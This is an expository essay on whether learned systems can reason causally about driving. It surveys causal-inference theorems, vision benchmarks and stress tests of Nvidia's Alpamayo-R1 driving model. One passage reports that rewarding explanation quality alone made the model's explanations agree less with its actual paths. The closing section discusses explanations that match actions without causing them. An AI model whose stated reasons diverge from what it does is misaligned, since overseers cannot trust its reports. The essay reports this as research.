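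The hierarchy theorem applies to every learner, including people, so it can't by itself explain why a person would succeed where a network fails. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against treating the theorem as proof that observation never reveals causes. Someone who already knows part of the causal structure, for example that the pedal controls the light, can often calculate an action's effect from observations alone.

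### Learners that act

A system can also avoid the theorem's limit by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, at the level of seeing, and reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the resulting rewards, at the level of doing. A driving system that practises in a simulator or on a test track is therefore not limited to observation, although in a simulator it learns only the causes that the simulator contains.

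Even a system trained on recordings can learn how to find causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate an expert who carries out experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and used the results to maximize one chosen variable. In training, D never affected E.

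The researchers then tested the network in episodes where E depended mainly on D, either directly or through other variables. The network ran its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. To do this, it had to intervene during the test, not just watch.

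This is good evidence against the view that a network can use only the causal links in its training data. It is weaker evidence about driving, for two reasons. First, the expert worked through the variables systematically, so the recordings contained proper experiments, whereas human drivers act for reasons that a recording leaves out. Second, the network could test every variable before it had to perform, whereas a car can test only some. It can creep forward to find out whether another driver will yield, but it can't run an experiment to find out whether a child will follow a ball into the road.

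Language may supply some of the missing causal information. In a further experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used training data in which several possible causes always occurred together, so the data alone could not distinguish them. Agents that also learned from written explanations could still generalise correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word, could also apply a strategy of causal experimentation after reading a few examples with explanations. Similarly, a system could learn from a sentence in a driving manual that braking turns on the brake light, which it might not learn from thousands of hours of video.

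### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a system must have causal knowledge if it copes with enough unfamiliar conditions. In their set-up, an agent makes a decision to maximise a score. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing one of its variables or shifting its values. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below that of the best possible policy.

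If the regret is zero for every such change and every random mixture of changes, an observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects the score. This holds for almost all environments of the kind the paper covers. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

The proof uses the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose braking is better than continuing by an unknown amount a after one change to the environment, and worse by b after another. The experimenter applies the first change with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. A perfect agent brakes when pa is greater than (1 − p)b. If it switches at p = 0.2, then 0.2a = 0.8b, so a is four times b. Repeating this with many mixtures reveals the probabilities that govern the environment, and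 these show which variables cause which.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. Driving breaks this assumption because other drivers react to what the agent does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that, according to its title, extends it.

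A sequel concerns new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can carry out sequences of up to n sub-goals. They prove that the choices of any such agent contain a model of what each action does. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

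√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.105, and longer sequences of sub-goals make it smaller.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, the bound is about 0.0067. An agent could satisfy it while treating a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible, or as more than seven times as likely as it is. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of P would take sequences of about 222,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn such rare outcomes. Rare events are often the dangerous ones in driving, so a car could be very capable by this standard and still have no useful model of them.

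They also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no world model. Lane-keeping comes close to this case, which fits Cummings's view that skill-based tasks are the easiest to automate. The main theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything in a finite world with fixed rules, but a driver can't see behind a parked truck. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove the requirement of full observability.

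Pursuing new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with a new environment. An agent might accurately predict both rain and other cars' use of wipers without knowing which causes the other. This does no harm until something changes only one of them, as when a driver washes the windshield on a dry day. Distribution shift changes the environment in this way, so a car's ability to follow many different instructions is poor evidence that it will cope with an unfamiliar city.

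The term "world model" also has no settled meaning. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and one can even regard a policy as containing one. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

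Both sides of the dispute about machine learning can cite these theorems. Someone who expects learning to succeed can point out that the theorems hold for any architecture and training method, and that training a system in many environments rewards it for learning a causal model. A critic can answer that the theorems also imply that a system without a causal model must fail under some changes, however well it has done so far. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one, and neither theorem shows whether driving data do.

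The theorems are also hard to use as a safety check. An engineer can conclude from them that a car has a good causal model only after establishing that the car copes with a wide range of changes, which is what the engineer wanted to find out.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

To call the lack of top-down reasoning "fundamental" can mean any of these:

- **Impossible in principle.** No system that learns from data could ever reason in this way.
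- **Impossible with present methods.** Today's training methods and networks can't produce such reasoning, but others might.
- **Not achievable with the speed and assurance that safety requires.** A learned system might reason well, but too slowly for traffic, or without enough evidence that it will do so reliably.

If learning from data cannot produce causal, goal-driven reasoning even in principle, developers should stop trying to build cars that drive on learned reasoning. If only present methods fall short, they should look for better ones. If the limit is speed and assurance, they could still use learned systems where something else can catch mistakes or where mistakes do little harm.

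### Cummings, Marcus and LeCun

Cummings has made all three claims at different times. In an interview with the podcast The Deep View, apparently from late 2024, she came close to claiming impossibility in principle. She argued that computer vision systems "hallucinate", or detect things that are not there, just as language models produce false statements, and that neither can avoid it. Her best example was the rotating lights on police cars and fire trucks, which confuse vision systems. She said nobody in her field knew how to fix this. But she also said the problem would remain under current ways of using neural networks unless there was a fundamental breakthrough, which makes it a limit of present methods.

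No known theorem supports the stronger claim. The hierarchy theorem restricts what a learner can infer from observation alone, but a network can also act, read explanations or start with assumptions from its designers. Occasional false detections don't prove that a system is unsafe either, since people make them too. Cummings told the podcast that she was asking only for something slightly better than the average human driver, and a system that sometimes hallucinates could meet that standard.

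In her September 2026 interview with Physics Today, she said generative AI gives unpredictable answers because neural networks are nondeterministic by design. Chatbots usually behave this way, but the randomness comes from a separate step that picks among probable words, and designers can switch it off. For example, Lampinen and colleagues used random sampling when their language model wrote explanations, but took the most probable answer when it chose between options.

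A driving network can likewise be deterministic and still be brittle. Brittleness is a better argument for Cummings's position because it makes safety harder to assure. If engineers can't tell in advance which small changes matter, a limited number of successful tests doesn't prove much about the next situation. Cummings also described tests in which cars with hands-free driver assistance approached an inflatable pedestrian at 40 mph a couple of hundred times. One system on the market could not detect it reliably. A pedestrian in the road is an ordinary hazard, so this result is stronger evidence about reliability than about top-down reasoning.

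One reply is that assurance doesn't have to come from understanding the network. Governments license human drivers on the basis of a short test and their later record, even though nobody can inspect their reasoning either. Designers can also work around a known weakness. Cummings herself suggested that a car should pull over when it detects an emergency vehicle and wait until the flashing lights have gone. That rule would reduce the risk without solving the vision problem, but such workarounds only help with weaknesses that somebody has already noticed.

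The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes present methods. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (August 2023), he argues that there is no end to unusual situations and that driverless cars depend too much on data and too little on reasoning. He quotes a 2016 interview in which he gave the example of a parade. A person who has hardly ever seen one can still work out that there are a lot of people in the road and that it's best to wait, but a network trained on individual pedestrians might not respond correctly to the crowd. He wanted researchers to look for new methods, and he has long favoured hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules.

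Marcus also concedes that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016. So at least some of the conditions that once seemed to support his argument became easier as developers improved the same general kind of system. His 2016 remark that these systems are "just memorizing things" fits poorly with the network that used a causal link it had never seen in training. But that network worked with only five variables and could test them all, so Marcus could reasonably ask to see the same result in traffic.

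Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence by predicting text, but he is optimistic about a different design that also learns. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that learns a world model, uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and chooses the action that best serves its goals.

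Richens and colleagues cite LeCun's proposal and see their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models. If a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, it makes sense to train that model directly, which also makes it easier to inspect and use for planning. But the theorem also implies that a general enough agent will have such a model whatever its design. LeCun's architecture might then be a more efficient way to build such an agent without being the only way.

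### Sutton and the developers

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for general learning methods in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use growing computing power eventually did better. By this argument, engineers should not hand-code top-down reasoning into a car, because a system with enough computation and experience will learn something better.

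In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), however, Sutton and David Silver argue that future systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In Pearl's terms, they want machines to learn by doing. Sutton does not defend copying human behaviour, so he can accept much of the evidence on causal confusion and still reject Cummings's conclusion.

Sutton's historical examples are the weak point of his argument when it is applied to driving. A chess or Go program can play millions of games against itself, under exactly specified rules, and losing does no harm. A driving system can practise this way only in a simulator, which may leave out the surprise that matters. A regulator also can't use a pattern observed over decades to judge whether a particular car is ready this year. Sutton's argument is therefore strong against the claim that machines can't in principle learn this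 kind of reasoning, but much weaker on how soon they will learn it and how to establish that a particular car is safe.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are each relying on a single network to learn to reason. Developers who take this approach have good reason to think they need less robustness than the theorems assume. Richens and Everitt's proof assumes an agent that can cope with changes to every variable in its environment, while a driverless taxi has to cope only with changes that occur in its operational design domain. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have some of the causal knowledge, but not all of it. Partial causal knowledge may be enough for a taxi that operates in one city.

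A learned world model could also let a car compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. But a model trained on ordinary driving may repeat the mistake about pulling out, predicting that the other car will give way because drivers in the recordings seldom pulled out unless the other car was going to do so. More recordings of the same kind would increase the system's confidence in this prediction without correcting it. Developers would have to add driving in which the car's actions do not depend on such hidden cues, either in simulation or in careful trials on a track.

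Developers also differ in how far they trust what their models have learned. Waymo uses a separate layer to check the learned model's paths. If the limit is in how well developers can verify the model, this precaution is sensible even if the model reasons about causes better than most drivers do.

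## Laboratory experiments on seeing objects in context

Experimenters can find out how a vision system uses context by changing one thing at a time. They can turn a familiar object to a strange angle, move it to an unfamiliar place, or alter one expected detail in an otherwise unchanged scene. If networks rely on resemblance to their training examples, as Cummings argues, strange angles and places should impair their recognition much more than people's. Altering an expected detail tests for the opposite fault of relying on expectations over what the picture shows.

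### Strange poses, new places and an elephant

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 computer models of objects from traffic scenes, such as school buses and traffic lights, against a plain background. A Google image classifier correctly named 83% of the renderings in ordinary views. When the researchers picked positions and rotations at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. Rotating a correctly classified object by about ten degrees was sometimes enough to cause an error.

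The 3% figure is hard to compare with human vision because random positions often put the object far from the camera, where the classifier was seldom right and a person might struggle too. Training the classifier on strange poses of these objects did not much improve its recognition of other objects of the same kinds, which supports Cummings's doubts about fixing each weakness by adding training examples. But the classifier's median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so low confidence gave some warning of an error.

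Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested how well a network recognizes the same kinds of animals in new places. They used photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest, taken by camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. A network trained on pictures from ten of the sites misclassified 19.06% of new animal pictures from those sites and 41.04% of the pictures from nine other sites. The mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

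Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the background, since cropping also makes a small animal fill the frame. When the biologists who labelled the pictures found a single frame unclear, they flipped through the neighbouring frames to follow the animal's movement. The network also improved when it could use its most confident answer from each short sequence, with its error rate at new sites falling from 41.04% to 34.53%.

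Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others. As they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, a leading object detector missed it in some positions and labelled it a chair in another. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room. Across 29 pictures, detections of the original objects changed substantially in 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object covered none of them.

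In another picture, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything except the cat corrected the label, so the surroundings had affected it. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that pasting leaves unnatural edges, which may cause some of the errors. They also cite earlier research in which people recognised objects out of context, but more slowly. Context therefore influenced these networks, though often towards the wrong answer. This contradicts a strict reading of Cummings's claim that they work only bottom-up.

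### How newer models compare with people

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same test. They rendered 51 kinds of object without a background and offered two possible names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%. Some people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed immediately by a flickering pattern of noise.

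| Viewer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network had already misclassified nearly half of the unusual poses. On the rest, the five image networks averaged 80.0% accuracy, while people were close to 100%.

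Gemini's score shows that a learned system can match people on this task. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether the score came from Gemini's training data or from its ability to reconsider the picture in light of the two names. A person who at first can't identify a tilted stretcher may recognise it after reading the word "stretcher". Unlike the image networks, vision-language models can do something similar, because they take in the names along with the picture.

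Recognising a turned object is easier than working out how it turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that 12 vision-language models detected rotations with 87.8% average accuracy but estimated the angle poorly, and their answers clustered around a few standard angles. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes models that could read both an original image and its rotated version, but almost never predicted from the original what the rotated version would show. Such prediction is closer to what Cummings means by filling in missing information.

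Newer models also have trouble with objects that don't fit their surroundings. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), the scene helped vision-language models identify objects that belonged in it but distracted them from objects that did not. *ORIC* (2025) tested 18 such models and gives an example in which GPT-5 found a computer mouse in an office but missed a train. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted objects into pictures of roads and found that whether detectors overlooked them depended more on their location than on the type of object.

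*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes a workaround for camera traps. A general detector first finds the animals, and a second network learns to identify them from a small set of labelled local pictures. This makes moving to a new region easier, but somebody still has to label pictures there.

### Feedback in vision

People needed time to recognise the unusual poses. The image networks in this test are feed-forward: the picture passes through their layers once, in one direction, so extra time makes no difference. The human visual system also has many connections that carry results from later stages back to earlier ones. Neuroscientists call this recurrent processing.

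Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that the first 80 ms or so of human vision is mainly feed-forward and that a noise pattern shown straight after a picture disrupts the feedback that follows. The disrupted feedback could explain why people who saw a picture for 40 ms scored about as badly as the networks, though they may just have needed more time to gather visual detail. Even at 40 ms, people did not make the same mistakes as the networks. All the networks called the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape. The networks correctly identified a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade, but people did worse on it.

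Feedback seems especially important for recognizing partly hidden objects. Tang and colleagues (2018) found that adding recurrent connections to a network brought its recognition of such objects closer to people's. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites Kar and colleagues (2019) as evidence that brains rely on recurrent processing for images that are difficult for networks. Ollikka and colleagues knew of no attempt to use recurrent processing in networks to recognize objects in unusual poses.

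Recurrent networks also learn from data, so if adding feedback closes part of the gap, that part was due to the one-way architecture rather than to learning from data. Feedback within the visual system is also different from reasoning about goals. Ollikka and colleagues note that signals from the brain regions that direct attention to what matters for a task probably take at least 150 ms to have an effect. People's scores on unusual poses rose by 18.6 points between 40 and 150 ms, and by 10.5 points after that. Much of the improvement therefore probably did not depend on goals or deliberate thought.

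Feedback may also help to produce illusory contours, such as the edges of the Kanizsa triangle, which Cummings used as an example of top-down perception. Baker and colleagues (2018) looked for the pixels that influence a viewer's decision about a shape. Pixels along the illusory edges influence people, but Baker and colleagues found no sign that they influenced networks, and concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours.

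*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) calls that conclusion too strong. Closure is the tendency to complete a broken figure, and the paper's title reports that networks show it. The paper looks for closure inside the network, where fragments that line up into a shape should produce a stronger response to the missing edges than disordered fragments do. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) cites another study whose title says that adding predictive feedback to a recurrent network produced illusory contours. These findings weaken Cummings's claim that learning algorithms cannot handle illusions, although a response inside a network may not affect its decisions.

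### When expectation overrides the image

Vision-language models often have the opposite problem. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures of familiar things with one feature altered, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. The models were right every time about the unaltered versions but averaged only 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, and 2.12% for animals' legs. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures matched what is usually true.

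Such models contained the information needed to count legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the part that processes images, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the backgrounds from the pictures raised the models' average accuracy to 38.14%. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image helped very little.

The misleading expectation can also come from the picture itself. In grids where the number of marks per cell followed a pattern that one cell broke, the models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time. Some of the benchmark is hard for people too, since those who answered under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

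Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested models on false illusions, which resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. For example, two circles look different in size because they are. Many models still reported an illusion. Vo and colleagues got a similar result when they altered six classic illusions to reverse the correct answer. The models were right 23.74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

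Models can also report whole objects that aren't there. *EyeQ* (2026) used reflections in a person's eye to identify the surroundings. Given reflections of a kitchen, one vision-language model reported a monitor in 86% of trials and a desk in 82%.

Newer models do better on some tests but still have this problem. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures that differed in one small count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores use the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a single person would probably do slightly worse.

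When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They did this far more often when a part was missing than when one was added. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures but scored 47.5% on altered ones, below the best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, at 64.6%. A high score on normal pictures therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are based on the details of the picture.

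Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning for the main test. Turning it on in four open-weight models raised average accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, but the researchers did not try this with the two commercial models. Making the models give more weight to the relevant part of the picture added 3.3 points on average across the 14 open-weight models. This suggests that the models had some of the evidence they needed but did not fully use it.

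The strength of the effect depends on the subject of the picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of ordinary counting pictures and 15.1% of edited ones, but it scored 85.1% on edited industrial pictures. Extra training can help, though perhaps only with similar cases. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small models on artificial drawings of animals with different numbers of legs. Both had scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' pictures of altered animals. After training, one scored as much as 34.6%, but the training brought little improvement on other altered objects.

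AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark scores, lists a much better but unconfirmed score of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on a benchmark named after the paper by Vo and colleagues. If the score is correct, some learned systems can now overcome most of the bias on that test. But a model may score well on a public test because its developers trained it on similar pictures, so the result needs checking with new pictures.

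### When to trust expectation

Cummings's claim that machine learning has no equivalent of top-down influence is too strong, because learned systems can acquire it. The harder problem is deciding how much weight to give expectations when they conflict with the data.

The usual answer is often more likely to be correct, even when a vision system detects something unusual. Suppose that one animal photograph in 10,000 shows an extra leg, and that a system detects every real extra leg but also reports a false one in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs. In a million photographs, it will report about 100 real extra legs and 1,000 false ones. Only about one report in eleven is correct, so the system will be right more often if it ignores these detections. If the false reports fall to 1 in 100,000 ordinary photographs, there will be about 100 real extra legs and only 10 false ones, and the system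 will be right more often if it reports what it detects.

Vo and colleagues tested the models mostly on altered pictures, so a habit that works well on ordinary photographs failed most of the time. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than they seem. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. A system that weighed the evidence properly would then expect more oddities and rely more on the picture. The models' average accuracy on altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. People did not need the warning, and their score stayed at about 98%.

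The right weight also depends on how bad each mistake would be. When a shape on the road has a one in eleven chance of being a person, the road is probably clear, but a car should still brake if hitting a person is more than ten times as bad as braking for nothing. Benchmarks that score only the most likely answer don't test this judgment.

### What still pictures leave out

Experiments with still pictures are of little use for understanding driving, because they involve no movement and usually no deadline. People in the test by Ollikka and colleagues had no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. A car at 30 m/s travels 60 m in that time. The four open-weight models gained 3.8 points by reasoning for up to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and the accuracy score does not account for the delay.

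In some ways a car has an easier task than a model classifying a single photograph. It receives a stream of images, and an object at a strange angle may look more familiar as the car gets closer. The car also may not need to identify the object exactly. Alcorn and colleagues point out that it must correctly estimate at least some attributes of an unknown object to respond safely. If it mistakes an overturned bus for a snowplough but gets its position and size right, it can still stop in time.

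A car can identify a bus correctly and still brake too late. Its errors can also compound, whereas in most of these laboratory tests a wrong answer has no effect on the next picture.

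## Tests of driving models that reason before acting

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car, and many also write a sentence explaining the manoeuvre. In that sentence, the model names what matters in the scene, infers what will happen next and gives a decision, which might be the top-down reasoning that Cummings finds missing. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models act on these explanations by removing or rewriting them and measuring whether the path changes.

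### From camera images to a path

Many of these tests use Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip maker Nvidia, because anyone can download and run it. According to Nvidia's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the original model works as follows:

1. Two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply recent images. An encoder turns each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
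2. A language model called Cosmos-Reason processes these tokens together with the car's recent motion and, if there is one, a route instruction.
3. The language model writes a short explanation that links a decision to its cause, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, or 64 pairs of numbers.
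5. Equations of motion turn these numbers into positions and headings, which the car's controller follows.

The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in a few steps, a method called flow matching. In training, a program mixes a recorded value a with random noise ε in the proportions ta + (1 − t)ε, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the record, a − ε. If the recorded acceleration is −2 m/s² and the noise is +1, the direction is −3, and five steps of 0.2 × −3 lead from +1 to −2. On the road there is no recorded value, so the network must infer the direction from the scene and the explanation. It has access to the language model's internal results for both, so the path can depend directly on the images, regardless of the explanation.

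Nvidia collected 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries for training and testing. The model first learned to predict paths, then learned from 700,000 video segments with written explanations. Finally, it was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good explanations, agreement between explanation and path, and safe, smooth driving.

Nvidia tried to keep causal confusion out of the explanations by having annotators choose from a fixed list of decisions and cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. But human annotators or a language model wrote the explanations afterwards, already knowing what the driver had done. The driving model therefore learned to give plausible reasons for an action, which may differ from the driver's own.

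### What the explanations added

The paper tests models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and several of its main results come from the smallest. One measure is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. In difficult scenes, a version that wrote explanations scored 0.868 m, compared with 0.994 m for a version that output only a path. In more ordinary scenes, the scores were 0.794 m and 0.834 m. The larger gain in difficult scenes would be expected if reasoning helps most where familiar patterns don't apply. But a car has to follow one path before the best of the six can be identified, so the scores overstate how accurate both versions would be on the road.

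Nvidia also tested the models in 75 demanding simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper describes as a 25% reduction. This difference amounts to less than one of the 75 scenes and is well within the stated uncertainty of two to three percentage points. The other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car, so these scenes could not test whether the model understood how others would respond. Nvidia's test car also drove in city traffic without human intervention, but the paper gives no distance.

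A further experiment shows that a model can learn to explain better while driving slightly worse. When Nvidia rewarded only good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the path's average error rose from 2.12 m to 2.19 m. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 and cut the error to 1.92 m, while the average grade stayed at 4.5.

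### Thinking while the car moves

On a powerful Nvidia graphics processor, the model took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path. Writing a 40-token explanation took 70 of those milliseconds, and a version that wrote no explanation took 29 in total. By the earlier calculation for a prediction two seconds ahead, the explanation makes up for this delay if it narrows the range of likely accelerations by about 7%.

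At the same rate of 1.75 milliseconds per token, a longer explanation of 500 tokens would take 0.875 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 26 m. The time also depends on the hardware and set-up. In a later study on an older processor, a 10-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo took 8 to 15 seconds per case, which is acceptable for research but too slow for driving.

In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) say that slow deliberation conflicts with the need to control a car within milliseconds, and that this conflict is fundamental and unresolved. They divide driving into three levels. The sensorimotor level covers detecting objects and operating the controls. The egocentric level covers responding to other road users, for example by braking behind a slowing car or planning a parking manoeuvre. The social-cognitive level involves common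 sense, traffic law and other people's intentions, as when a driver slows down because a ball has rolled into the road and a child may follow it.

The survey's lowest level resembles skill in Cummings's SRKE scheme, and its highest overlaps with knowledge and expertise. But the survey orders tasks by how much interaction they involve, while Cummings orders them by uncertainty. Applying a right-of-way law at a quiet junction is social-cognitive in the survey and closer to rule-based behaviour for Cummings. The example of the ball and the child shows why the conflict over time matters, because the inference is among the hardest the survey describes and the driver has perhaps a second to make it.

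Waymo describes a different arrangement in *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data over time for quick decisions. A slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare and complex scenes. Both feed another network that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates paths. In Waymo's example, there may be room to drive past a burning vehicle, but the slow component can signal that the car should take another route.

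Alpamayo-R1 writes an explanation before every path, which delays even a simple decision to stay in lane. A separate fast component could keep the car in its lane and brake for obstacles while the slow one works out that the vehicle ahead is on fire. This would help with hazards that are visible from far away, but much less with the child, because the car may have to react before the slow component finishes. Nvidia's paper suggests that future models could reason only when a scene is dangerous or ambiguous. The car would then need a quick and reliable way to identify those scenes.

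### When the explanation changes, the path changes

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), two Nvidia employees, ran the largest stress test of Alpamayo-R1. In *Lost in Fog*, they corrupted the images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, two levels of artificial fog, darkening, and brightening. They compared the model's explanation and path for each of the 15,968 corrupted cases with those for the clean originals.

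The explanation changed in 34% of cases. In those cases the path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. By the paper's formula, each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points of the path, so if every point moves by the same distance d, the result is 8d. On that assumption, 21.8 m corresponds to about 2.7 m per point, and 4.1 m to about half a metre. The paper counts anything over 5 m as unsafe and suggests that such a deviation could carry a car across several lanes, but 5 m may mean only about 0.6 m per point.

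The average error against the recorded human path confirms this reading. It rose only from 2.00 m with clean images to 2.30 m under the strongest noise, which would be impossible if half of the paths had moved by more than 20 m at every point.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and changed paths. They calculated it from only eight points, one for each type of corruption, by comparing the share of explanations that changed with how far the path moved, on average. Averaging nearly 2,000 cases into each point removes almost all the variation between individual scenes. Across the 15,968 individual cases, the correlation is 0.53, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variance in how far the path moved (0.53² ≈ 0.28).

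Stronger corruption could change words and paths independently, which alone would produce a high correlation between the averages. This can't fully explain the result, because the correlation within a single type of corruption was still between 0.38 and 0.64. But that correlation may arise because some scenes are harder than others and disturb both outputs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the outputs are only correlated and that one need not control the other.

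Chance may also contribute. Under the weakest noise, the average error rose by only 0.01 m, yet paths with changed explanations moved 12.8 times as far as the others. In many of these cases, the model seems to have switched to a different but about equally accurate path. The action expert starts from random numbers. The researchers reset the random number generator before each run, but an explanation of a different length may use a different quantity of numbers before the path begins, so the path would start from different noise. An experiment that fixed the starting noise separately could show how much this affects the path.

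The test still revealed two weaknesses. The model described a lane as clear just as confidently with badly corrupted images as with clean ones, so its wording gave no warning that the images were poor. Its error also increased most at stop signals and behind other vehicles, where mistakes are especially dangerous. The paper reports that vehicle following had the lowest error with clean images, and concludes that the model is most brittle where it performs best. But the follow-up, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), reports a higher clean-image error for vehicle following (1.75 m) than for lane keeping (1.31 m) or passing (1.54 m).

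In another part of the stress test, stopping the model from writing an explanation raised its average error from 2.06 m to 2.33 m. This is evidence that generating text helps, but the text's meaning may not be the reason, because the extra tokens also give the network more computation and match the conditions it was trained under. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that a better control would replace the explanation with meaningless text of the same length.

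### Agreement without cause

An explanation can match the action and still have no effect on it. Suppose a model has learned from the images to stop at red lights, and has separately learned to write that it is stopping for a red light. The text and the path will agree at every junction because the light causes both. If somebody changes the text to say that the light is green, the car will still stop. Checking whether the text and path agree, which Pearl would call seeing, therefore can't show whether the text affects the path. To find that out, a test has to change the text and leave everything else alone, which Pearl would call doing.

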